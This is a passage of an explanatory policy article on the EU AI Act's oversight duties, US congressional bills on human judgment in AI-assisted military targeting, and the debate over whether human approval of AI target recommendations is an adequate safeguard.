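The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains much more specific duties for what it calls high-risk systems. Article 14 requires designs that let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against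 outsiders who try to change their output, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's oversight duties can therefore protect a radiologist who reviews an AI's marks on a mammogram, but not an officer who reviews targets recommended by a military system. The duties for high-risk systems were generally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

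Even where the Act applies, it does not set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch wrong recommendations. A developer could meet Article 14 with training and an override button, although experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias does not by itself make people much better at catching wrong advice.

### The debate in Congress

In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would close the gap in the US directive. The bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI used to plan operations, develop targets and recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". President Trump had also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that month, so the two efforts may produce different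 rules.

The Senate committee's more detailed version would require training in how to question and override AI outputs, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and realistic tests of whether systems resist interference. It would also create a register of failures, but this could easily miss successful deceptions because a crew that destroys a convincing decoy will report a success.

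A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow exceptions to its limits on autonomous weapons only if a system makes no more errors than trained human operators. This comparison is sensible for ordinary mistakes but could be misleading when an adversary is trying to deceive the system.

Just Security finds that the Senate bills don't specify basics such as how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. An officer who approves hundreds of targets against a deadline might meet a requirement for human judgment while exercising little of it. In July, three House members also introduced a bill on human judgment over lethal force. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a requirement for AI-enabled weapons. As with the current directive, the bill's reach would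 depend largely on whether software that only recommends targets counts as part of a weapon.

On 16 September, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio (2026) reported that evening, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

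The Pentagon has continued to expand its use of autonomous systems. In early October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 2 December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the next steps towards setting it up. The new command could write common standards for reviewers or just increase the number of targets they receive. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still urging lawmakers in *Questions for Congress* to ask the Pentagon how it uses AI in targeting and what protects civilians. Congress usually agrees on the final defence bill in December or January, so the provisions on AI could still change.

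### Whether human approval is an adequate safeguard

Supporters of the present approach have a reasonable legal argument. In 2021 NSCAI, a commission that advised Congress on AI and national security, concluded that armed forces can lawfully use AI-enabled weapons if a human commander or operator authorises their use and the systems are properly designed and tested. It also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this. On this view, human approval is one of several safeguards, including testing, legal advice and command responsibility, so it doesn't have to catch every error by itself.

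Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems with a single display. Reviewers could spend the time this saves on checking. People also made terrible targeting mistakes long before AI, and the use of an outdated map at Minab may have been another human error. In the West Point experiment, cadets who could see the aircraft seldom abandoned a correct answer because of an AI's advice.

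But commanders can use the time they save to attack more targets instead. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, says the pattern so far is more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) cites the group's research on the risks to civilians from Israel's automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. The published target counts are consistent with Article 36's claim, but proving it would also require the number of reviewers.

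Clark raises a different problem, the loss of checks during planning. In conventional planning, many specialists contribute and check one another along the way. If software does most of that work, it may be almost impossible to see how it reached its result, and a single approval at the end replaces several earlier chances to notice a mistake. To restore those checks, an army would have to keep some specialists working from the original evidence, so it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

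NSCAI's conclusion also depends on proper testing, which has to cover the human reviewers as well as the machine. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring this, since it would mandate assessments of how people and AI systems work together. Those assessments would be useful against an adversary only if they included decoys and false records that the reviewers did not know about in advance. Even without such tests, approval by a named officer has value because investigators know whom to question after a strike, but that comes too late to protect the people at the target.
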